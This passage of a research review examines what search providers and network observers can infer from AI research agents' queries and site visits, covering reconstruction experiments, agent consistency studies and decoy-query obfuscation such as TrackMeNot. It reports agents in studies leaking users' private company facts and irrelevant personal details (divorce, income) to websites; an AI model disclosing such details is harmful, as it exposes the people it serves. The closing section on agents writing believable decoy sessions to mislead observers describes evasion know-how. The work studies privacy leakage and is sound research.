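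Private files and saved memories are harder to guess than a prompt. A copy of the MediConn agent without the company's documents would have no reason to search for the 20% figure, so rerunning it with exactly the right question could produce different searches and make that question look wrong.

Companies also change their products. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over four days in July 2026, running each prompt 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Most of the Gemini responses carried the model label "Flash", but 93 carried "3.5 Flash" and 46 had no label. Perplexity's responses had no labels. The answers did not differ consistently by label, but an outsider cannot always tell which version is running. Search results change too, so proxy traces made months later may differ even if the model is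 the same.

### How much chance matters

Even a perfect copy will not repeat every query, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) makes the general point that simulation cannot perfectly predict an agent whose randomness the simulator cannot predict. An observer can still infer something about a research agent's question from its queries if runs on the same question resemble each other more than runs on different questions do.

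Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 HotpotQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, GPT-5 2.4, Gemini 3 Pro 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B 4.2. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on about half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when their ten runs followed at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Reruns should therefore best predict an agent's actions on questions it usually answers correctly.

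When an agent repeats a task, the order of its steps seems to be more stable than their details. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on repeated runs of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order in which a model used its tools scored 0.87, and the details it entered, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. For vague requests, the score for details fell to 0.52. An observer may therefore predict an agent's strategy better than its exact queries, especially if the user wrote a vague prompt. About 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, which is another reason for a search provider to test each step separately.

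### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known evidence that copies of a model resemble each other comes from written answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. A model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

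*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores lack a proper baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which share neither a subject nor a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request. Some of it remains unexplained, because the original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. The original study also had no human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the Hivemind is real.

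They also dispute its main example, in which models' metaphors for time seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Many rarer comparisons also appeared, and some answers offered several. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Still, one dominant choice makes answers easier to predict than two equal groups would, since guessing "river" would have been right about four times in five.

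An observer of searches needs a baseline that compares closely related questions, such as how much a company owes and whether it can pay. Telling apart answers to unrelated requests is too easy a test, because an observer seldom has to choose between a question about hotel debt and one about soup. Comparing the different ideas in answers to one request doesn't help either, because the observer wants to know which request the agent received.

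Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing human answers in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each of 23 open models to each of 390 prompts in 13 languages, and compared them with about three human answers per prompt.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
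| two different people | 0.657 |

The first and last rows compare one model with several people, because Davey and colleagues could not give one person the same prompt 50 times with no memory of earlier attempts. These rows therefore don't show that a model repeats itself more than a person does. The fairer comparison, between different models and different people, gives a gap of 0.093, less than half as large. In Basque, however, the human answers were more alike than the models' answers.

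Like the researchers, an observer can use the same model to predict an agent but usually has to predict a person from other people, so the uneven comparison is the relevant one for a stranger's searches. The middle row suggests that even a different model might be a better guide to an agent than one person is to another.

The answers varied much more in wording than in meaning. When Davey and colleagues compared the sets of four-character strings in two answers, the overlap was only 0.275 for answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from two people. All three studies measured open-ended writing. The scores may not apply to search queries, which are much shorter and which an agent writes to find something rather than to be original.

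### How alike repeated searches are

A few studies have measured searches directly, mostly on small agents or short tasks. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling*, Murali, Coelho and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of an agent on each question and compared the words of their first queries. They used a distance that is 0 when two queries contain the same words and 1 when they share none. For an agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the typical distance was about 0.2, which is the distance between two nine-word queries that share eight words.

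One question asked for the number of the NASA award that supported R. G. Arendt's work on a paper linked from a news article. All four copies put the journalist's name, the article's date, the website, Arendt's name and "NASA award" into their first query, and three added the word "number". An observer could have read the question almost directly from any of these queries. All four also found the same wrong award.

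Copies that started with similar queries also tended to send similar queries later, though the correlation was moderate (0.42). Making the model's choice of words more random improved its results, but less than a change to the software did. Murali and colleagues had the model write 16 possible first queries at once and started four runs from the ones that differed most. The typical distance rose to about 0.85, and on questions that combine several facts, the chance that at least one of the four runs found the answer rose by an average of five to seven percentage points across the models tested. Developers may therefore make agents harder to predict in order to get better answers. An observer with the same software could still reproduce the wider range of first queries, but would need more runs to cover it.

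Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded the search queries reported by Perplexity and ChatGPT. They tested 400 combinations of prompt and country, and every run used the same query in 298 of them for Perplexity but only 2 for ChatGPT. Still, the ChatGPT counts imply that nearly a quarter of all pairs of runs used the same query, so an observer with 50 proxy traces would often find a match. The websites shown in two runs overlapped by an average of 0.54 for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.85 for Perplexity, where 1 means the same sites. Perplexity's figure covers every source it displayed, while the other two cover only cited sources, which may explain part of the gap.

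Longer research reports vary far more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google Deep Research the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. A typical report cited 79 web addresses, but two reports typically shared only one or two of them, a median overlap of just over 0.01. The names and terms in the reports overlapped by 0.12. Countries and known hacking groups recurred much more often than security products, probably because there are fewer of them to choose from. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compared three runs each of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's deep research tools on one prompt. Even with the most consistent tool, about 70% of the references changed between any two runs.

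These results can be consistent with the near-identical first queries. Small differences can add up over a long run, and an agent may open many pages that it doesn't cite. Pykälä and Kaski also counted two pages on the same site as different, whereas a network operator would see the same site name both times. Both studies of deep research measured citations, so they do not show how much the queries behind the reports overlapped, but they suggest that an observer should not expect one rerun to reproduce the list of pages in a long report.

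### What extra copies add

If copies of a model make the same mistakes, running more of them adds little evidence. Suppose each of n instances produces an estimate whose error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For independent instances it would be σ²/n. The n correlated instances therefore carry the same weight as

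n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 instances and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. No number of copies can take it above 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

| Copies | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

This matters when an observer has guessed the user's prompt, because each proxy run then has one error from chance and another from the wrong guess, and the runs share only the second error. If the two errors contribute equally to the variance, r is 0.5, and 20 runs with one guessed prompt are as informative as 1.9 independent estimates. Two runs with each of ten independently guessed prompts would be as informative as about 13. The observer should therefore vary whatever is uncertain, such as the prompt or the model version, before repeating the same set-up.

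The same limit applies when a user runs 20 copies on one question and the observer sees all of them. If every copy reads the same private file or misreads the same clue, the later traces mostly show the observer what the first already did. The user also gains little from the repetition. In Mehta's tests, using the majority answer from three runs instead of a single answer improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points, because the runs often made the same mistakes.

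The r in the formula is a correlation between errors, so similarity scores such as 0.857 cannot be used for it. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, the intraclass correlation, to study how consistently agents answer questions correctly, with up to 64 runs per question. This measure compares variation between questions with variation between runs on the same question. Applying it to traces would require repeated runs on many related questions, scored on some feature of the searches. The 0.5 used here is only an illustration.

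### Same question, different users

An agent's consistent habits help an observer link sessions about the same question, even from different addresses, but they are less useful for deciding whether those sessions belong to the same user. Suppose an agent starts with the same query, word for word, in half of its runs on a question, whoever is using it. Seeing that query from two addresses is then equally likely whether one user ran the task twice or two users asked the same question, so the match doesn't help the observer tell which happened.

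Matching queries could be much better evidence of a single searcher when people write them than when agents do. If a person repeats her own wording 40% of the time but matches a stranger's only 2% of the time, identical queries are 20 times as likely if one person wrote both than if two people did. Users of a popular agent get some protection because their queries look alike, unless a query contains something that few others would know.

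## What observers have recovered from agents' searches

Three experiments have measured what agents' traces reveal. In the first, an observer who saw only the names of the sites an agent visited could usually tell the kind of task and roughly what it was about. In the second, an observer who read the agent's queries could often state one of its questions precisely. The third counted how often shopping agents gave websites personal details that the task didn't require. None tested whether an observer could work out why the user wanted the answer.

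### Rebuilding a prompt from site names

Jeong and colleagues tested an observer that sits on the network, like an internet provider, and sees site names and timing but no queries or pages. The prompts came from three sets of 50, 60 and 53 topics written for TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems. The researchers kept 20 topics from each set for testing. Their main agent was GPT Researcher, an open-source program that splits a prompt into sub-questions, searches for each one and writes a report. It visited an average of 65 to 78 sites per prompt, depending on the set.

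The attack has three steps:

1. Run the agent on known prompts and record the sites it visits. These are the proxy traces.
2. Give a language model (GPT-4o in most tests) five of these traces, each with the prompt that produced it.
3. Show the model a new trace and ask for the most plausible prompt.

One of the five example traces contains six site names. Two belong to Aire Serv and Sylvane, which deal in heating, cooling and air treatment for homes, and the rest belong to background services such as advertising. The user wanted to know what makes a dehumidifier good value for money. Anyone who recognised the two companies could guess the general subject, but not whether the user was asking about dehumidifiers, air conditioners or one of several other products.

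GPT-4 scored each reconstruction by first breaking the real and the guessed prompt into sets of three items: a goal such as "compare" or "plan", a type of source, and a topic. It then rated how well the two sets matched, from 0 to 1. The functional score measures whether the two prompts describe the same kind of task, and the topic score measures whether they cover the same subjects. A score of 0.8 means very similar, 0.5 somewhat related and 0.2 weakly related.

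For the 20 test prompts from the 2014 Session set, the average functional score was 0.770 and the average topic score was 0.520. The observer therefore usually identified the kind of task, such as comparing products or planning a trip, but often had the wrong product or only the general region. The paper's abstract describes this as recovering "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in the prompts, which is an average score, not the share of prompts guessed correctly. When a language model instead judged whether the guessed prompt would lead an agent to do essentially the same task, the average was 0.415, despite instructions to be lenient. That is just above the range of 0.1 to 0.4, which is labeled "only loosely connected" on the model's scoring scale.

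Those results come from the combination of agent and prompts that leaked the most on the functional score:

| Agent | Test prompts | Functional score | Topic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | Session 2014 | 0.770 | 0.520 |
| GPT Researcher | FedWeb 2013 | 0.755 | 0.540 |
| GPT Researcher | Dynamic Domain 2016 | 0.585 | 0.430 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 5 from Session 2014 | 0.680 | 0.480 |
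| AutoGen | Session 2014 | 0.565 | 0.400 |
| Browser-Use | Session 2014 | 0.540 | 0.390 |

The Deep Research row is hypothetical, because that agent browses from OpenAI's servers and the user's internet provider can't see which sites it visits. Running GPT Researcher on open models instead of GPT-4 barely changed the scores on the Session prompts (0.735 and 0.520). A user who switches to a local model for privacy therefore keeps the prompt from the model's vendor but still reveals about as much to someone watching the network.

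### How much of the score comes from the trace

GPT-4o scored 0.665 on function with no example traces and 0.770 with five. Its topic score rose from 0.465 to 0.520. Adding more examples, up to 15, brought no clear further gain. An observer who has never run the agent can therefore reach most of the five-example score by knowing what the sites are about. With only 20 test prompts, the functional gain totals 2.1 points, so a few prompts could account for most of it.

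Jeong and colleagues did not report how well an observer would score without seeing a trace. A blind guess could do fairly well on function, since many of the prompts are requests to learn about or compare something. In the test closest to a blind guess, the observer saw 2% of the sites (one or two names per prompt) and still scored 0.345 on function and 0.275 on topic, so a score of about 0.3 is weak evidence that an observer has learned anything specific.

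Also giving the observer the time of each visit helped little. The functional score fell to 0.725, the topic score stayed about the same at 0.525, and the lenient judge's score rose from 0.415 to 0.455. Full page addresses helped much more, with scores of 0.810 on function, 0.620 on topic and 0.600 from the judge. An employer that decrypts traffic on its own network might have those addresses, but an internet provider normally doesn't.

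The observer doesn't need a powerful model either. Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run on a laptop, scored 0.675 on function and 0.475 on topic with the same examples. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best topic score, at 0.570.

The set-up probably made the traces more revealing than they would be in everyday use. The researchers told AutoGen and Browser-Use to visit at least five pages before answering, because AutoGen tended to summarise search results without opening any. They also left out the largest open models, partly because these often answered from memory without searching, which would leave no trace on the network.

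Jeong and colleagues say that research agents visit 70 to 140 sites per query, and contrast this with people's sporadic browsing. The highest average, 144, comes from AutoGen, whose log recorded every request the browser made, including those for advertisements and trackers. A person's browser makes such requests too, so the 144 should be compared with all the sites that browser contacts, not just the few the person chose to open. The 144 may also cover more than one prompt, because the paper lists it beside a test with 21 to 35 prompts per user. GPT Researcher's logs contain only the pages it visited, so its 65 to 78 sites are the better estimate for one task.

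### What a week of sessions reveals about the user

Jeong and colleagues separately tested what the observer could learn about the user from a week of browsing. They used 50 invented people, each described by 32 traits such as age, religion, occupation and political views. For each person, they picked five traits and had GPT-4o write three to five prompts for each of seven sessions, revealing the chosen traits openly or by implication. AutoGen ran the prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the traits from the sites it visited. Three of the people were examples, and 35 remained for testing after the researchers removed those younger than 18 or older than 70.

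After three sessions, the observer typically scored above 0.7 on six to ten of a person's 32 traits. After seven sessions, it scored above 0.7 on 12 to 14, and on 19 in the best case. The average score rose from 0.68 to 0.73 for occupational traits and from 0.48 to 0.56 for personality and outlook. Linking sessions therefore helps an observer of agents, as it helped observers of people's search histories.

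The highest scores were 0.98 for health insurance and 0.90 for whether the person was a military veteran. Most Americans have health insurance and few are veterans, so a model could score well on both by guessing the most common answer. All three example profiles were non-veterans, and a model that copied them without looking at the sites would usually have been right about veteran status. Occupation and religion are harder to guess without looking at the sites, but the paper gives no score for always choosing the most common answer, so the amount of leakage is uncertain for every trait.

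GPT-4o had also deliberately worked some of the traits into the prompts. Those traits mostly scored above 0.7, while the others often scored above 0.5. These scores don't show how often real users mention their religion or immigration status to an agent, and a user who never does would presumably reveal less.

### Reading the queries

Gurung and colleagues tested an observer that, like a search provider, can read the queries. They built the tasks from the documents of three invented companies and a fixed collection of web pages. Each task is a chain of sub-questions, 3.4 on average, in which the answer to one helps identify the next. Of the 1,001 chains, 790 require both company documents and web pages, 207 only company documents and four only web pages.

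The team chose questions that were likely to lead an agent to reveal private facts. While building the chains, they had a model write two or three searches for each question that linked two documents. They dropped the question if none of the searches contained the linking value, such as the 20% in the MediConn task. An agent can solve the tasks without revealing private facts, but because the questions were selected this way, the rates for ordinary office research would probably be lower than those below.

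They measured three kinds of leakage:

- **Intent leakage.** The observer lists the questions it thinks the agent is researching, up to twice as many as there are sub-questions. A judge compares the list with the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 means the observer got one sub-question substantially right, and 5 means it got several or most of them. Both count as leakage.
- **Answer leakage.** The observer receives a list of private questions about the company's documents and answers at least one of them correctly from the queries.
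- **Full-information leakage.** The observer states at least one private fact correctly without seeing the questions.

The headline figure, "privacy leakage", is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. It excludes intent leakage, which is the relevant figure for whether searches reveal a question. A task in which the observer works out all the questions but none of the answers therefore counts as having no privacy leakage.

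StepFun-3.5-Flash, an open model, acted as both observer and judge. The main agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which the team tested before and after training it to do the tasks better. The training rewarded the model for searching in the right place, finding the document with the answer and choosing to read it, but did not penalize revealing queries. The test used 344 chains about a company absent from the training tasks.

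| Measure | Before training | After training for task success |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with every sub-question right | 48.7% | 59.3% |
| Web queries per task | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Intent leakage | 51.1% | 63.5% |
| Answer leakage | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| Full-information leakage | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| Privacy leakage | 34.0% | 51.8% |

All the measures of leakage per task rose. The number of queries nearly doubled, but intent leakage rose much less, perhaps because one clear query is enough to reveal a sub-question.

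One task shows what the extra queries can add. The model had to find how much of MediConn's infrastructure had moved to the cloud by early 2025, in which month the company reached that milestone, and which technology company disclosed a major cyberattack by a foreign state in January 2024. The untrained model sent three queries, only one of which named MediConn, and leaked its intent but no private facts. The trained model sent five, including "MediConn Solutions cloud migration 70% completion milestone Q1 2025 month official announcement". It had found the 70% figure in a private document, and the observer recovered that figure after the model searched the public web for a date that was also in the company's files.

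### When extra queries are not the cause

Gurung and colleagues suggest that the trained model did better partly by sending more queries, which also gave the observer more evidence. Better-aimed queries can also reveal more even when their number hardly changes. When another small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, received the same training, its queries rose only from 4.3 to 4.8 per task, but intent leakage rose from 22.0% to 44.4% and privacy leakage from 25.9% to 43.9%. The model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks before training and 6.9% after, so many of its earlier queries may have been too confused to reveal a question.

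More capable agents don't always reveal more. The team also tested six open models without extra training. Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most tasks (63.6%) and had the lowest privacy leakage (9.7%). Its intent leakage was 25.8%, about half that of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Chroma Context-1 had almost the same intent leakage (25.3%) but solved only 15.2% of the tasks.

### How the choice of observer changes the result

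The intent figures depend heavily on which model reads the queries. Gurung and colleagues gave the same queries from 100 of the test tasks to Claude Opus 4.7, again as both observer and judge. Intent leakage for the untrained agent was 51.3% with StepFun and 96.3% with Opus. For the agent trained on task success, it was 71.0% with StepFun and 99.0% with Opus. Privacy leakage also rose with Opus, but by less, from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained agent.

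Opus may be better at guessing the questions, or it may mark the guesses more generously. The experiment changed the observer and the judge together, so it can't separate these explanations. In a comparison of 300 other runs, Opus gave an average intent score of 4.40 out of 5 and StepFun gave 3.27. Their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody systematically checked whether people would agree with either judge. Changing the observer made a much smaller difference in the tests on site names, where GPT-4 marked all the guesses. This gives some reason to suspect that the marking contributed to the difference here.

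Even so, 96% isn't absurd. The observer succeeds by recovering just one sub-question, and the first query about MediConn's password policy is almost identical to one. The untrained agent named the company in 42.9% of its queries. A correct guess here is also better evidence of leakage than a good functional score in the test on site names. Someone who hasn't seen the trace may guess that a user wants to compare things, but is very unlikely to guess that she wants to know when MediConn tightened its password rules.

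The observer did have an unusually clear view, since it received every query from one task and no others. Gurung and colleagues call their set-up a stress test for this reason.

### Details the task did not need

Queries can also reveal things about the user that have nothing to do with the question. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studies this from the position of a shopping website. In the main example, a user asks an agent to find affordable glucose test strips on Amazon. Her emails and chats also show that she has type 2 diabetes, is divorced and has an income of $1,000 a month. The researchers count the diabetes as relevant to the task, and the divorce and the income as irrelevant (though the income arguably bears on what she can afford). If the agent searches for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women", it unnecessarily reveals her divorce to Amazon. It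 can also reveal the divorce by clicking on a filter or a product for divorced people.

The team gave 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay to two agent programs, Browser-Use and AutoGen, each running on three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs. With GPT-4o on Amazon, Browser-Use directly revealed irrelevant details 905 times through clicks and other navigation and 182 times in typed text. AutoGen did so 223 times through navigation and four times in text. The website receives all of these disclosures, but an observer who reads only the search box would miss most of them.

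The totals count events, so an agent that clicks on three filters for the same preference adds three to the count. The details also vary in sensitivity. One example in the paper is a preference for Bluetooth, which few shoppers would mind revealing.

These counts measure what agents disclosed, not what an observer would infer. GPT-4o-mini labelled the disclosures using the user's full prompt, a list of the irrelevant details and the agent's stated next goal, none of which a website operator has. If the prompt says that the user is divorced, GPT-4o-mini can label scrolling through products for single mothers as a hint, but a website operator might think someone was buying a present. The problem is smaller when the agent types the detail out in full.

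With Browser-Use on Amazon, GPT-4o's typed text implied irrelevant details 325 times, compared with 12 times for o3. The difference seems to come from what each model kept in its notes. In Roh and colleagues' logs, GPT-4o carried details such as marital status for five to ten steps, while o3 kept only its immediate goal. Roh and colleagues instead attribute the difference to GPT-4o being the stronger model, which is hard to accept because o3 is newer and built for reasoning.

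The irrelevant details don't seem to have helped the agents. When the researchers removed them from the prompts, Browser-Use's task completion rate rose in five of six comparisons, by up to 17.9 percentage points. In a small test with 13 user profiles, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised the disclosure rate from 58.9% to 86.0%.

A person shopping for diabetes test strips has little reason to type that she is divorced. An agent that is given both facts in the same block of text has to work out which one matters. Agents might therefore reveal more than people do about the circumstances behind a request, even when both reveal the request itself.

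### No people on the same tasks

None of these experiments compared agents with people doing the same tasks, so they show that agents' traces leak information but not whether they leak more than a person's would. Jeong and colleagues say that agents browse differently from people, but they cite earlier work for this and didn't measure it themselves.

The gap between agents and people might be smaller than the agents' scores suggest. Someone who wants a good dehumidifier will also visit sites that sell them, and an observer might recognise the subject from three such sites as easily as from 70. The trained agent, however, searched the web for the month of a milestone recorded in MediConn's own files, which an employee would have little reason to do.

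The experiments also provide little evidence about strategy. Every observer saw a complete session before guessing, and none had to predict the next query. Intent leakage includes sub-questions, which are part of the agent's plan, but working them out afterwards is easier than predicting which one comes next.

### From the question to the purpose

An observer can recover a user's question exactly without knowing why the user wants the answer. Jeong and colleagues discuss a prompt about recognising depression and seeking medical help for a friend. An agent might visit the same clinics and advice pages if the user were asking about herself. A reconstructed prompt that left out the friend could still score well on both function and topic, because the scoring treats kinds of task ("learn", "plan" and "book") as the user's intent, though each can serve many purposes.

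The queries about MediConn's password rules could likewise come from an employee writing a security report or a criminal looking for a weak point. If both are equally likely beforehand and would give an agent the same prompt, the queries don't help an observer tell which one wrote it.

Let U be the purpose, G the question and T the trace. If the purpose affects the trace only by determining the question, then

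P(u | T) = Σ P(u | g) × P(g | T),

where the sum runs over the candidate questions. Suppose the trace makes one question certain. The sum then reduces to P(u | g), the share of people with that question who have that purpose. If 70% of the people who ask about signs of depression are asking for themselves (an invented figure), an observer who reconstructs the question perfectly should say 70%. Another fifty queries about depression would not change that.

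The size of the gap depends on the question. Most people who ask how to appeal a visa refusal have had a visa refused or are helping someone who has. P(u | g) is then close to 1 for a narrow group of purposes, so the question reveals most of the purpose. A question about a company's password policy fits a much wider range of purposes.

The formula fails when the agent knows the user's reasons and acts on them. If the words "for a friend" lead it to search for ways to support a depressed friend, the trace contains evidence of purpose that the question about symptoms did not. The details that Roh and colleagues counted can reveal purpose in the same way. A single query that repeats a phrase from the user's emails may reveal more about purpose than a long, systematic search.

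### When the purpose is rare

Purposes that an observer most wants to detect, such as planning a crime, tend to be rare, and this makes even a good detector unreliable. Suppose one session in 10,000 has a harmful purpose. A detector flags 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million sessions, these numbers give:

| Sessions | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
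| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged sessions, or about 0.9%, are harmful, and the rest are false alarms. A flagged session is still about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, so the flag helps an observer decide where to look first.

For half of the flagged sessions to be harmful, the detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate to about one in 11,000 while still catching 90% of the harmful sessions. The classifier that looked for pancreatic cancer in people's searches had a lower false-alarm rate, one in 100,000, but at that setting it caught only about 5% of the cancer group.

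A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the detector's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 harmful sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so 45% of the sessions it flagged would be harmful. A different program that read the same queries would not do as well, because it would share many of the detector's mistakes. The observer would need information from outside the trace, such as the prompt or what the user did with the answer. Researchers who studied fund managers' downloads also needed the managers' trades.

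Agents could cause more false alarms. Suppose a student asks an agent for a report on bank fraud. The agent follows a standard outline that includes how criminals avoid detection, so it searches for that too. A student doing her own research might never have typed that query. If such searches raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the share of flagged sessions with a harmful purpose would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

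## Whether decoy queries or slower pacing hide intent

A searcher can try to hide their intent from an observer by adding decoy queries, putting less information in the real ones, or searching more slowly. Researchers have studied decoy queries the longest, mostly using human searches.

### TrackMeNot

A decoy query is one that a searcher sends only to mislead an observer or dilute what they can infer. TrackMeNot, a Firefox plugin introduced in 2006, automatically mixes decoys into a person's searches. The search provider can still read every query but, if the plugin works, can't tell which ones the person wrote.

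*On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* (Peddinti and Saxena, 2010) describes how the browser plugin TrackMeNot generates decoy queries. The plugin starts with a list of phrases from news feeds and popular searches. It picks one at random, sometimes alters it, and sends it to the search engine. It also adds words from the results of the user's own searches to the list, so the decoys gradually move towards the user's interests. To look more human, it clicks on some results and can send several related queries in a burst.

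Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot on 60 users from AOL's three-month search log. They replayed each user's searches from the third month with the plugin running. They trained classifiers on the user's searches from the first two months and on 42,334 decoys from a separate copy of the plugin. On average, the classifiers identified 48.88% of the real queries and mistook 0.02% of the decoys for real ones.

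The classifiers' success varied widely between users. They found over 99.9% of the real queries for ten users, who searched either only at weekends or on both weekdays and weekends, but an average of about 39% for the other 50. These figures use the best result from three classifiers. A real observer couldn't be sure of picking the best classifier without knowing which queries were real.

The observer also needed the search history of the user being observed. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on one user's past searches and tested them on three other users, the classifiers found none of the real queries. They had apparently learned each person's recurring subjects rather than general features of human queries.

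### Finding real queries without a history

Al-Rfou, Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, separated the queries without using anyone's past searches. People often send several queries on one subject, while TrackMeNot picks most of its decoys at random. The attack has three steps:

1. Score how close in meaning each query is to every other.
2. Group the queries by these scores.
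3. Label the largest group as real and ignore the rest.

Al-Rfou and colleagues tried this on four logs from three people. The paper doesn't give the share of real queries in each log, but it can be calculated from the other figures.

| Queries in the log | Share that were real | Share of labelled queries that were real | Share of real queries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | about 43% | 100% | 15% |
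| 131 | about 31% | 100% | 25% |
| 305 | about 23% | 87% | 19% |
| 600 | about 10% | 12.5% | 7% |

In the two shortest logs, every query the method labelled as real was real, but it found only five real queries in one log and ten in the other. In the longest log, it did little better than picking queries at random. Over several days, TrackMeNot had sent so many decoys on the same subjects that the decoys formed large groups of their own.

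An agent's session would probably be easier to pick out from decoy queries than a person's searches would be. If an agent sends four queries about one hotel company within a minute, those queries will stand out among unrelated decoys.

### Whether more decoys help

Peddinti and Saxena also ran TrackMeNot at five speeds for the same user. Their most consistent classifier found 56.25% of the real queries at every speed, up to ten decoys a minute. They concluded that sending more decoys may not hide a user's queries any better.

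That conclusion is based only on how many real queries the classifier found, not on how many decoys it labelled as real. If the plugin ran day and night for 30 days at ten decoys a minute, it sent 432,000 decoys. The classifier mistook 0.06% of them, or about 260, for real queries. Suppose the user made 32 searches that month. The observer would have 18 of them mixed with about 260 decoys, so only about one query in 15 would be real.

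At 30 decoys an hour, the classifier mistook no decoys for real queries, so the observer would be left with only the 18 real ones. The faster setting may therefore have protected this user better than the paper suggests, but it needed 20 times as many decoys and would still have let the observer narrow more than 432,000 queries down to 278.

### Hiding the query or hiding its subject

Good decoys can hide which query is real but still reveal its subject. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023), in *Web Privacy*, give the example of someone who searches for "Hiking in Sardinia" while a program sends slight variations of the same query. An observer can't tell which version the person typed but knows she is interested in hiking in Sardinia.

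Houssiau and colleagues analyse programs that send a block of N different queries at once, one real and the rest decoys. They require that an observer find it hard to pick out the real query, to work out its subject, and to pick out the query even after learning the subject some other way. They prove that the last two requirements conflict, which limits the protection any such program can provide.

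A block of 16 equally plausible queries shows why:

| Queries in the block | Chance of guessing the subject | Chance of guessing the query | Chance of guessing the query if the subject is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 subjects, one query each | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 | certain |
| 4 subjects, four queries each | 1 in 4 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 subject, 16 queries | certain | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |

The 15 decoys provide 4 bits of uncertainty, which the program can divide between the query's subject and its details. An observer who already knows that a firm wants to buy a hotel company will immediately recognise the only hotel query among 16 subjects.

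The analysis covers one query at a time, and Houssiau and colleagues note that an observer could do better by comparing successive queries. Suppose an agent sends five queries about a hotel company, each in a block with 15 decoys on unrelated subjects. An observer who sees only one block has a 1 in 16 chance of picking the real query. But if only one company appears in all five blocks, the observer can easily identify it. Decoys therefore need to form believable sessions, with their own follow-up questions.

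### False interests in a real search engine

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Firc, Klusáček and Malinka (2025) tested decoy queries on Seznam.cz, a Czech search engine that shows users the interests it has inferred from their searches. They created accounts with the same age and sex and sent 30 queries a day about sport, technology and travel from each. One account also sent 90 decoys a day, each made of one to three random dictionary words in one of four languages.

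After ten days, the inferred interests of the account with decoys differed markedly from those of an account without them, but its search results had changed little. Seven decoys per real query changed the inferred interests more than one decoy per query did. Decoys in Czech alone had a larger effect than decoys in eight languages. In another test, the inferred interests still shifted when the decoys began after five days of ordinary searching.

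These changes don't show that the search engine stopped identifying the real interests. Firc and colleagues measured the overlap between two accounts' lists of interests, and false additions reduce the overlap even if every true interest remains. If one account has ten true interests and the other has the same ten plus 30 false ones, the overlap is 10/40, or 0.25. An advertiser would waste money on the second account, but if travel is one of the ten true interests, someone looking for people interested in travel would still find it.

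Firc and colleagues also assumed that the search engine wouldn't try to filter out the decoys. They acknowledge that it could with enough effort, since strings of random words in several languages don't resemble an ordinary person's searches.

### Decoys that agents write and research

Peddinti and Saxena's classifiers separated the queries that TrackMeNot's users wrote from those the program generated. An agent has an advantage over those users because the same model can write both its real queries and its decoys, so an observer can't use the difference between human and machine writing to find the real ones. The agent can also research each false question from start to finish, which creates believable sessions, which random phrases don't.

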